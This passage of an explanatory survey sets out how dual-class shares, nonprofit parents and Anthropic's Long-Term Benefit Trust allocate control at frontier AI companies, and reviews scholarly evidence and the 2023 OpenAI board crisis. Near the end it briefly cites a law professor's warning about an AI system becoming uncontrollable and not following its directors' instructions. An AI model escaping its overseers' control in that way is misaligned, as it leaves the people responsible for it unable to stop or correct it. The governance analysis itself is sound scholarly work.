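# Corporate governance scholars on dual-class shares and control of frontier AI companies

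## Who holds the votes at the leading AI companies

A company with dual-class shares has two or more classes of stock, one of which carries more votes than another. Founders use the structure to raise money from outside investors without handing them control. Law and finance scholars have argued over it for decades, mostly about whether it costs those investors money, and now apply the argument to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Founders hold most of the votes at several of these companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate bodies that choose directors and are supposed to guard a public mission. A bad decision at one of these companies could hurt its shareholders or people who own no stock in it, but most of the scholarship measures only the harm to shareholders.

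### Shares, votes and boards

A share normally gives its owner a vote and a claim on the company's profits and value (the cash-flow rights). Shareholders elect and remove directors, and they vote on a few major matters such as mergers and changes to the charter, the document that sets the rights of each class of share. They do not vote on prices, products or whether to release an AI model. The directors form the board, which appoints and oversees the chief executive and can dismiss them. In a 2023 explanation of its structure, Anthropic noted that the rights to elect, remove and sue directors belong exclusively to stockholders. Controlling a company therefore mostly means controlling its board elections.

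A controller is a person or group with enough votes to decide most shareholder matters. If every share has one vote, a shareholder must own more than half the company to be certain of control. Ten-vote shares make control much cheaper. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 10 with ten votes each, and the public owns 90 with one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, with only 10% of the equity. The gap between those two percentages, here nearly 43 points, is called the wedge.

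More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *e* of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares that nobody else has, casts 10*e* / (1 + 9*e*) of the votes. This is a majority when *e* is more than one eleventh, or about 9.1%. Ten-vote shares therefore still tie control loosely to ownership. They usually turn into one-vote shares when their owner sells them or gives them away, so a founder who sold or gave away 8 of the 10 shares in the example would drop to 20 of 118 votes, about 17%. A hardwired vote removes this tie, because the charter gives the holder a fixed percentage of the votes, however little equity the holder owns.

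Two legal forms complicate the question of who holds the votes. In the first, a nonprofit parent chooses the directors of the business it sits above. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors usually pick their own successors, so investors in the business cannot vote the nonprofit's directors out.

The other form is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference to the Associated Press (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that, on Gadinis's account, the directors' duties obliged them to sell even if they thought him the wrong owner for a public square. Directors of a PBC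 could have weighed that objection. But PBC status changes only what directors may consider, not who elects them, and Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the form does not make directors accountable to anyone besides stockholders.

### Five developers in December 2026

| Company | Holder of control | Share of votes | Share of equity | Who elects the board | What ends the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
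| Anthropic | Seven co-founders (general vote); Long-Term Benefit Trust (board majority) | Founders: 50.1%, plus the votes on their ordinary shares. Trust: no general vote | Founders: roughly 10%. Trust: none | Trust elects four of seven directors; the general vote elects three | Founders: fewer than three left for 90 days. Trust: no end date, but others can amend its powers |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Does not depend on a share count: sole right to appoint and remove directors | 26% | The foundation | Investors elect no directors and cannot vote the foundation out |
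| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | Over 80% | About 42% | Shareholders, so in practice Musk | Musk's consent |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% (2025) | About 13.5% (2025) | Shareholders, so in practice Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg's consent, or his sale of enough ten-vote shares |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Just over half (2025) | Roughly a tenth (2025) | Shareholders, so in practice Page and Brin | Their consent, or their sale of enough ten-vote shares |

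SpaceX, the simplest case, listed on the Nasdaq in June 2026 in the largest initial public offering (IPO) to that date. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) describes xAI, which develops the Grok models, as a division of SpaceX. In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, the finance professors Adams and Ferreira (2026) report that the public's Class A shares carry one vote each, while Musk and a small group of insiders hold Class B shares with ten votes each. Musk has 42% of the equity, which would give him at most 88% of the votes under this structure. His actual share of the votes is above 80%, which is consistent with other insiders holding some of the Class B stock.

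Meta and Alphabet work the same way. Zuckerberg's 13.5% stake in Meta in 2025 gives him 61% of the votes by the same formula. Alphabet has two controllers, Page and Brin, and neither has a majority alone, so other shareholders would decide the outcome if the two disagreed. In all three companies, the controller's power comes from the ordinary shareholder vote, and directors who tried to act against the controller could lose their seats at the next election.

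At OpenAI, power comes from the right to appoint directors. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the commercial company has been a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns only about a quarter of the equity, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that under a memorandum with California's attorney general it keeps the authority to appoint and remove every director. The memorandum also covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

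It is harder to establish how independent the foundation is of the company it controls. Many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, however, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Ordinarily, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The foundation can intervene, but its directors have to be willing to use that power against colleagues, as OpenAI's board briefly did when it fired Altman in 2023.

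### Anthropic's two centres of power

Anthropic filed its registration statement for a public offering on 26 October 2026 and completed the offering on 20 November. Its *Form S-1* (2026) sets out five classes of stock. Class A is the ordinary stock that the public can buy, and it carries one vote a share. Class N has the same economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one. Classes F, T and E have no economic rights and exist only to carry votes.

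The founders' power comes from a single Class F share. It belongs to a limited liability company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. The share carries a fixed 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, so issuing more Class A stock does not dilute it. The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* that the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement shortly before the filing.

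The Class A shares together carry the other 49.9% of the votes. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Anthropic's seven founders already hold a much larger share of the votes than of the equity, and their pledged donations would widen the gap. According to Lichtenberg, each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, and a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. By those figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they all do, they will hold about 2% of the equity and still have 50.1% of the vote. With ordinary ten-vote shares, they would have lost control by making the same gifts.

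The founders hold this power as a group, and four of the seven can decide how to vote the Class F share. If no majority of the remaining founders agrees, the charter splits the share's votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which in effect passes the decision to the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. This is a sunset clause, a term that ends unequal voting on a set event, though five of the seven would have to leave to trigger it. Anthropic's board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and staggered terms slow any attempt to replace a board.

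Class T is also a single share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The share has no part in the general vote, but it lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. The founders fill the other three seats through their control of the general vote. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the outside lawyers who advised Anthropic on the trust's design explain that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted a board that would answer to more than investors.

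This division matters most for the chief executive's job. A majority of the board can dismiss Dario Amodei, and the founders cannot directly replace the four directors needed for that majority, even with their 50.1%. Musk and Zuckerberg face no comparable risk of dismissal.

The trust is formally the stronger party on the board, but it has been slow to use its position. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that in early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats. That left the board with six directors, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break most ties. The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they exert influence through the people they put on the board.

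*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that, under the final prospectus, existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee, so she hears in advance whom the trustees want to appoint. Although notice gives the committee no veto, the trust and the founders are less separate than the share classes suggest.

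### How the trust can lose its powers

Class T has no expiry date, so the trust's power can end only through an amendment. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it expected most changes to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also included "failsafe" provisions that allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic said it included these provisions because the trust was an experiment and might go wrong.

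Critics thought this showed that the trust had little real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had published neither the thresholds for overriding the trustees nor any evidence that the trust could do something stockholders disliked. The charter in force before the offering did not settle the matter. It let Class T become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops inferred that any power to override the trustees had to lie in the trust agreement, which was not then public.

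The public offering changed who could override the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The employees have their own class, Class E, which votes only on certain limited matters. On this reading, the founders cannot overrule the trust alone, but they do not need outside investors to do it. Outside investors probably do need the founders, because they cannot reach a majority of the general vote without Class F when an amendment requires one. The hardwired vote therefore protects the trust from investors who want higher returns, but it also makes the founders indispensable to any attempt to overrule the trust.

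Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company largely as they see fit until enough of them leave, and the trust to take over after that. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. KSL notes that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if Class T passed to somebody with no interest in the mission.

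Large investors have little formal say in how Anthropic is governed. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but according to Zinner, they held only Class N shares, which carry no general vote. Some suppliers, including Google, however, have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, so it has reason to keep these suppliers content. Zinner cautions that the contracts do not show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure the company.

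### Who should have the last word

Supporters of founder control argue that some good ideas look bad to investors for years. Adams and Ferreira accept that separating votes from cash-flow rights can give a visionary freedom to work, but they note that any arrangement that protects visionaries who are right will also protect those who are mistaken. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel object more strongly, arguing that a controller whom nobody can remove may pursue private benefits of control, which are gains from being in control that other shareholders do not share.

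Giving investors the final decision would answer that objection for investors, but it would do less for everyone else. Anthropic argued in 2023 that customers and suppliers can negotiate their terms with a company, while the general public has no contract through which to demand compensation for the risks it bears. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is ordinary economics that companies can cause harm they don't pay for, and a shareholder vote does not fix that.

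Mission guardians are supposed to fill the gap, but the public whose interests they guard has no vote on them. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five trustees for decisions of this size is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." An Anthropic trustee needs the support of fellow trustees to stay on, and is subject to whatever power the founders and employees have to override the trustees.

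Scholars therefore disagree about whether founders, investors or mission guardians should make the final decisions, and about who should be able to remove them when they decide badly.

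## The case against permanent founder control, and the data that test it

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel argue mainly that founder control becomes harder to justify over time. They also doubt that companies should list with dual-class shares at all, but most of their argument doesn't depend on that doubt. Even if the founder is the best person to run the company when it lists, that is less likely to remain true as the years pass, and the founder will usually have reasons to keep control anyway.

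Their main example is the media company Viacom. Sumner Redstone was one of the most successful people in Hollywood when Viacom adopted dual-class shares in 1990, and investors had little reason to object. By 2016 he was 93, and a lawsuit alleged that he was too ill to read or speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of the equity but had no influence over the fight for control. The founders of Snap, which makes Snapchat, were 26 and 28 when the company listed in 2017 with a structure that could keep them in control for fifty years.

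### Why the costs grow

The danger comes from combining secure control with a small stake. A manager who owns little of an ordinary company may waste its money, but shareholders can replace that manager. A sole owner can't be dismissed but bears the full loss from any mistake. A controller with 10% of the equity and most of the votes can't be dismissed either, and spending a dollar of the company's money on something only they want costs them just ten cents. Economists call the resulting losses to owners agency costs.

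Bebchuk and Kastiel expect these costs to rise after listing. Founders age, industries change, and some structures let a founder pass control to an heir who may be unfit for it. Controllers also tend to sell shares to diversify their wealth, and dual-class stock often lets them do this without losing control. A controller who bore ten cents of each dollar the company lost may then bear only five.

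Meanwhile, the benefits of founder control shrink. A founder's special skills may matter less in a mature company, and protection from impatient investors is useful only while the person it protects leads well.

### When a controller turns down a better deal

A founder who still owns shares would seem to have a reason to give up control once it starts to hurt the company, because the shares would rise. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that this reason is often too weak. Let *α* be the controller's share of the equity and *B* the value of the private benefits that the controller would lose. Suppose that a change would raise the company's value by Δ*V*. The change could be a sale of the company or a unification, which converts all the stock to one class with equal votes. The controller gets only *α*Δ*V* of the gain but bears the whole loss of *B*, and so agrees only if

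*α*Δ*V* > *B*, which is the same as Δ*V* > *B*/*α*.

Suppose a controller owns 10% of a $1 billion company and gets $50 million of private benefits. The stake is worth $100 million, so the controller's position is worth $150 million in total. A buyer who pays every shareholder the same price must offer more than $1.5 billion for the controller to gain by selling. The controller would refuse any offer between $1.05 billion and $1.5 billion, even though it would make the shareholders better off as a group after counting the controller's loss. If the controller's stake were 5%, the buyer would have to offer more than $2 billion.

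This depends on the buyer paying everyone the same price. If the buyer could pay the controller an extra $50 million for the votes, the obstacle would disappear. The survey by Adams and Ferreira describes a 2012 study by Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka of 142 American companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Whenever a buyer took over one of these companies, holders of both classes received the same price per share, as the example assumes. But buyers had acquired about half of the companies by 2004, the same rate as for similar single-class companies, which suggests that controllers did not routinely refuse good offers.

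### The condition applied to Anthropic

Bebchuk and Kastiel wrote before Anthropic existed, so the following calculation applies their condition but is not their own result. Based on the share counts that Lichtenberg took from Anthropic's S-1, the founders' combined *α* is roughly 10%, so they would refuse any change that added less than about 10 times *B* to Anthropic's value. Once they have made their pledged gifts, *α* falls to about 2% and the threshold rises to about 50 times *B*.

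For example, if control is worth $1 billion to the founders, they would now give it up only for a change worth more than $10 billion to the company. After the gifts, the change would have to be worth more than $50 billion. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 7*B* for Zuckerberg at Meta and 2.4*B* for Musk at SpaceX. Anthropic's threshold can rise so high because its charter fixes the founders' vote at 50.1% no matter how much of the company they own.

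These multiples predict the founders' behavior poorly because the model assumes that founders care only about their own money. If they care just as much about the money their charities receive, the gifts barely change their incentives. *B* also covers very different motives. One founder might refuse to sell because they enjoy running the company, and another because the buyer might release dangerous models. Shareholders lose the same premium either way, but the public might welcome the second refusal.

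The model also leaves out the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's directors. A merger ordinarily needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the trust adds a second possible veto on a sale without removing the founders' veto. But the trust's directors could dismiss a chief executive who was no longer fit for the job, a protection that Viacom's public investors lacked.

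### Setting an end date

Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a sunset clause under which a dual-class structure would expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless a majority of the shareholders unaffiliated with the controller voted to extend it. A founder whom investors still trusted could therefore stay in control.

They prefer a fixed date to the triggers companies more often choose. A clause triggered by the founder's death or departure does nothing about a healthy founder who has become bad at the job. A clause tied to an ownership level addresses low equity but not poor leadership, and the controller can avoid it by keeping just enough shares. Anthropic's clause ends the founders' special vote only when fewer than three of them remain, so like other event triggers, it does nothing about founders who stay but lead badly.

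*Extending dual-class stock*, a law article, proposes that the original charter set the conditions for extending a dual-class structure when its term ends, so that investors know them when they first buy.

One objection to mandatory sunsets is that investors knowingly accept perpetual control and pay less for the shares, so the founder bears the cost and regulators have no reason to interfere. Adams and Ferreira report some support for this in work by Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) on 253 dual-class listings of the 1990s. These companies sold at lower prices relative to earnings, but their later returns were not unusually poor. One reply, suggested by Bebchuk and Kastiel's condition, is that a discount at listing compensates the first buyers but does not make the controller more willing to fix the structure later. In the same sample, the 37 companies that unified their shares within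 five years gained 5 to 6% around the change, which suggests there was still value to recover.

Another objection is that founders would stay private to avoid a time limit. They might, but those who went public would still get a decade or more of secure control and a chance at renewal.

For AI companies, the length of the term may be a bigger problem. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so even a ten-year sunset would leave its founders in control until 2036, and they may make the decisions that worry people most before then.

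### The case for leaving founders in control

The law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani gave the best-known defence of founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that an entrepreneur may see value in a plan that investors cannot yet assess, and needs control to carry it out. If the plan works, all the shareholders profit in proportion to their shares, so control is more than a private benefit that the founder takes at their expense. Bebchuk and Kastiel can accept much of this for a young company, but they disagree with Goshen and Hamdani about how long the plan stays valuable and who should judge whether it still is.

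Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015) argue that separating votes from equity can make it easier to replace a controller. Adams and Ferreira (the same Ferreira) present this argument at length. Suppose a large shareholder runs a company and a challenger could run it better. If votes are attached to shares, the challenger has to buy a large block of stock. The incumbent knows more about what that stock is worth under the present management and may use this knowledge to hold out for a higher price, so that a deal good for both of them fails. If the votes can be transferred separately, the incumbent can hand over control, keep the stock and profit from the challenger's better management.

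In the simplest version of this argument, there are no private benefits, so *B* is zero and Bebchuk and Kastiel's obstacle disappears. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large *B* is and whether a challenger can pay for it. In another version, any controller must hold a minimum stake, perhaps to limit bad behaviour after the change of control. The best arrangement then gives the departing controller a large payment in company shares.

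This may not help much at Anthropic. A challenger could not simply buy the founders' special vote and take their places, because that vote ends when too few founders remain.

### What happens to companies as they age

Bebchuk and Kastiel's account implies that dual-class companies should lose value relative to single-class companies as they age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, tested this on American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. They paired each of 563 dual-class companies with a single-class company in the same industry that had listed within two years of it and had between half and twice its assets. If several qualified, they chose the one with the closest profitability.

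The researchers measured value by Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the year of listing, it averaged 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for their matches, a premium of about 14%. When the researchers controlled for other differences, the premium faded and, from about the seventh year, became a discount that settled at around 0.2. The timing is uncertain, and in two of their three extra tests the discount appeared only from the ninth year.

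Some of the details also fit the theory. The early premium came from companies whose founder-managers were younger than 49, the median age. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the wedge had widened. The average wedge grew from 15 to 23 points over eight years, according to Adams and Ferreira. Anthropic's wedge is already at least 40 points and would be at least 48 after the founders' gifts. Only about a fifth of the dual-class companies unified their shares within a decade, as one would expect if controllers resist giving up power.

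Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar pattern in a 2019 working paper on 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015. Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026) have since replaced that paper with *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*. In the 2019 version, as Adams and Ferreira summarize it, young dual-class companies traded about 9% above their single-class peers but then lost more value as they matured. Their productivity and innovation also worsened relative to those peers. When mature companies announced plans to unify their share classes, their shares rose 4.4%, while young companies saw no gain. About two-thirds of the companies had sunset clauses, but most depended on share sales or ownership levels that the controller could influence.

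This is decent evidence for the life-cycle story for the average company, but the AI developers are not average. Cremers and colleagues could not find single-class matches for 132 of their 695 dual-class companies, mainly because the single-class companies were too small, and the AI developers are among the largest companies ever to list. Family businesses also make up much of the older data. Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues (2025) found that families controlled 89% of the dual-class companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American stocks.

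Anderson and colleagues also found that outside shareholders of dual-class companies earned extra returns, apparently as compensation for the risk. A low share price therefore does not prove that people who bought at that price lost money. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that listed with dual-class shares from 1980 onwards returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks in the three years after listing. These figures cover too short a period to test an argument about what happens after ten years.

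It is also hard to separate the effect of too many votes from the effect of too little equity. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. According to Adams and Ferreira, the study's only result that holds up under all its methods is that companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity. If so, the founders' shrinking stake may be a greater risk to Anthropic's shareholders than the 50.1% vote.

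### Do founders keep their jobs?

If dual-class shares entrench founders, chief executives might be expected to stay longer at companies that have them. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with two similar single-class companies each. The median time from listing to the chief executive's departure was 5.6 years at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the single-class ones. Acquisitions explained the whole difference, since 32% of the single-class companies were sold, against 16% of the dual-class ones. Apart from sales, both groups lost between 7 and 8% of their chief executives a year, and poor performance accounted for similar shares of the departures.

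Adams and Ferreira found much the same result in 3,290 American listings between 2000 and 2025, 466 of them dual-class. Over the first ten years, a chief executive could expect to stay 6.24 years at a dual-class company and 6.53 at a single-class one, a difference too small to matter. Founders stayed about a year longer than other chief executives, but dual-class shares made no clear difference to how long founders stayed.

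These findings count against the idea that dual-class shares make a chief executive unsackable, but they are weaker evidence about control itself. Larry Page and Sergey Brin left their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019 and kept their votes. Many of the chief executives in these samples probably never had control to begin with. Field and Lowry (2022), also in Adams and Ferreira's survey, found that the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes in nearly 60% of dual-class listings. There is also little long-run data. Adams and Ferreira could confirm only 21 founders who were still chief executive 11 years after a dual-class listing.

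Bebchuk and Kastiel's condition concerns controllers who refuse to sell, so it would predict the lower rate of acquisitions in Aran and colleagues' data. The lower rate does not prove that controllers refused to sell, because buyers may have had other reasons to make fewer offers.

### Cause and effect

None of these comparisons shows that dual-class shares caused the differences. Companies choose their share structures, and a founder whose company is in high demand among investors can get both a high price and extra votes. If that demand later fades, the company will lose value even if the extra votes did no harm. Cremers and colleagues warn that most of their results fit this explanation too.

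Lel, Netter and colleagues (2025), in *Dual‐Class Shares and Firm Valuation*, tried to avoid comparing companies that chose different structures by measuring how the whole stock market reacted to regulatory events. Returns rose when an event made dual-class shares less likely and fell when it made them more likely. These reactions reflect what investors expected, and investors may have been wrong. Adams and Ferreira also describe a 2025 study of Belgium, whose parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934. Investors welcomed the ban at companies that had adopted the structure late and slightly disliked it at companies that had started with it. That again fits the life-cycle story, though Adams and Ferreira question the study's statistics and whether Belgium's early and late adopters resemble young and mature companies elsewhere. They conclude that the overall evidence on how dual-class shares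 affect company value remains inconclusive.

### Harm to people who own no shares

Shill (2023), in *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock*, argues that this debate leaves out the public. Henry Ford owned most of his company's stock, so he could overrule dissenting shareholders when he built the River Rouge factory. Today, his descendants have 40% of the votes with about 2% of the equity. Shill worries that dual-class shares let one or two people direct the resources of an enormous company, for personal as well as business ends, without owning most of it. He thinks the Supreme Court has made this more serious by expanding the constitutional rights of corporations.

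Giving shareholders more power would only partly solve this problem. They might stop a founder from spending company money on a personal political cause, but they have less reason to stop profitable conduct that harms outsiders. Shill therefore looks for remedies in government contracts as well as shareholder proposals.

He supports his case with legal argument and hypothetical companies. The statistical studies cannot settle whether he is right, because they measure things like share prices, productivity and how long chief executives keep their jobs. If an AI company released a dangerous model and its share price rose, the rise would count as a gain in value under Cremers and colleagues' method.

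## What happened when boards put a mission above profit

Scholars who study whether boards have protected the public have to rely on a handful of cases in which directors put a mission ahead of investors and met resistance, because share prices don't measure this. The best-known case is OpenAI's, where a nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him four days later.

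### Four days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019, its directors moved the work into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by a Harvard law professor and a doctoral candidate (Fried and Reiter, 2026), reports that the directors still chose their own successors, fully controlled the subsidiary and apparently had no duty except to carry out the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI warned investors that they might lose their whole investment and should view it "in the spirit of a donation."

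It also capped investors' profits, but at a high level. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calculates that with a cap of 100 times its $13 billion investment, Microsoft could have made $1.3 trillion before reaching it.

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors told Sam Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the AI researcher Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. They publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which held 49% of the subsidiary, heard the news only minutes before the public did.

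Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return but had no voting power to force it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." On 19 November, the board named another interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues for a new research team.

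That offer decided the matter. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and publicly said he regretted his part in the firing. The directors still had the same legal powers as on the 17th, but if they used them, they would soon control a company with almost no staff. Altman came back, and of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board, as the business school IMD noted at the time.

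People still disagree about why the board acted. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that some directors thought Altman was commercializing products too fast and withholding information from them. They learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But according to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) reports that in 2026, the year a jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former directors testified that Altman had misled them.

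The testimony supports the explanation based on trust, which makes the crisis a less clear test of mission against profit than it first seemed, because any board may dismiss a chief executive it cannot believe. The two explanations overlap, since directors judging whether a product is safe depend on the chief executive for information about it. It is clearer that the board lost because employees and investors could take the business elsewhere and the directors could not stop them.

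### Tallarita's lessons and his warning

Less than three weeks after the firing, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita published an article on it. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, drew five lessons and what he called "one dire warning." Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) lists the lessons in order:

1. A company that is serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives, which traditional corporate governance does not do.
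2. Even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive, and nobody has yet designed one that reliably does.
3. Making directors independent is not enough. They also need some encouragement to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions or incentives tied to it.
4. The best hope for private governance of AI safety, if there is any, is to make safety profitable.
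5. AI companies should take great care over who sits on the board, and look for "cognitive distance" between directors and developers in how they see the risks. The board that fired Altman may have had too many AI experts for this, and the new one too many mainstream business people.

Matteo Gatti, who reviewed the article for the online law journal Jotwell, explains why Tallarita was so pessimistic about corporate structure. Microsoft could have hired Altman and his staff, in effect buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A charter that restricts a company cannot stop its employees from doing the same work elsewhere. Investors also prefer companies that might make them rich, so a company that ruled out putting profit first would raise less money than a rival that left the question vague. In an industry that needs a lot of capital, the vaguer company would probably win.

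Tallarita's advice to make safety profitable avoids both problems, but only where safety can be profitable. If a dangerous model would earn more than a safe one, the company still needs directors who will give up the extra profit.

The warning comes from the economics of incomplete contracts. No contract can foresee everything, so companies give someone the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In an emergency, the board can use that right to stop a project. This assumes that the project can be stopped, and Tallarita asked what would happen if an AI system became uncontrollable. He called for "extraordinary legal controls" of the kind that governments apply to nuclear proliferation and biohazards. He concluded that good corporate governance could help during a transition but could not replace public governance of catastrophic risks in the long term.

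This conclusion depends very little on what happened at OpenAI, since ideal directors or a regulator would have the same trouble with a machine that didn't follow their instructions. The argument therefore most strongly supports rules that apply before anyone builds such a system.

In November 2026, Tallarita discussed Anthropic's S-1 on a Lawfare podcast. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) describes a conversation about the company's public benefit status, trustees and share classes, and about what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust only partly meets the standard Tallarita set in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake, so they have no financial reason to favor profit, but they also don't gain anything by pursuing the mission.

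### How profit wears a mission down

Tallarita borrowed the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it in 2017 for the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and raise its profits by letting it pollute. Many shareholders may dislike the plan, but each holds too few shares to affect the outcome, so they don't feel responsible for it and sell. Directors who foresee such a bid make the company dirtier before one appears, to keep their jobs. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

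Hart and Zingales suggest dual-class shares as one defense, because a founder with most of the votes can refuse the dirty bidder. Bebchuk and Kastiel treat a controller's power to refuse a good offer as a cost to shareholders, but Hart and Zingales show how the same power could benefit the public as long as the founder continues to care about the public.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power but left themselves open to pressure from employees and suppliers. Both companies gave these groups, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders," large interests in future profits. AI companies rely unusually heavily on scarce researchers and on the computing resources of big technology companies, so superstakeholders can push a company towards profit even without votes. The chapter's main evidence is OpenAI, where employees held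 equity and Microsoft was both investor and supplier.

The theory explains the employees' power better than it explains their motives. Some of the 700 who signed the letter were surely thinking about their shares. Others may have been loyal to Altman, or angry at a board that had given them almost no explanation. Sutskever signed three days after helping to remove Altman, and it is hard to believe that he did both for money.

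According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's employees can now join the founders in overruling the trust. If the chapter is right about how equity affects employees, this gives a vote to one of the groups most likely to want the trust overruled.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Fried and Reiter agree that mission-minded directors may do too little, but they think the opposite danger has received less attention. They study what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who choose their own successors and can override investors. These guardians answer to nobody, and a company can't easily pay them for good work because "benefit humanity" is too open-ended a goal to measure. A guardian is an extreme version of Bebchuk and Kastiel's controller in that a guardian has no equity to lose.

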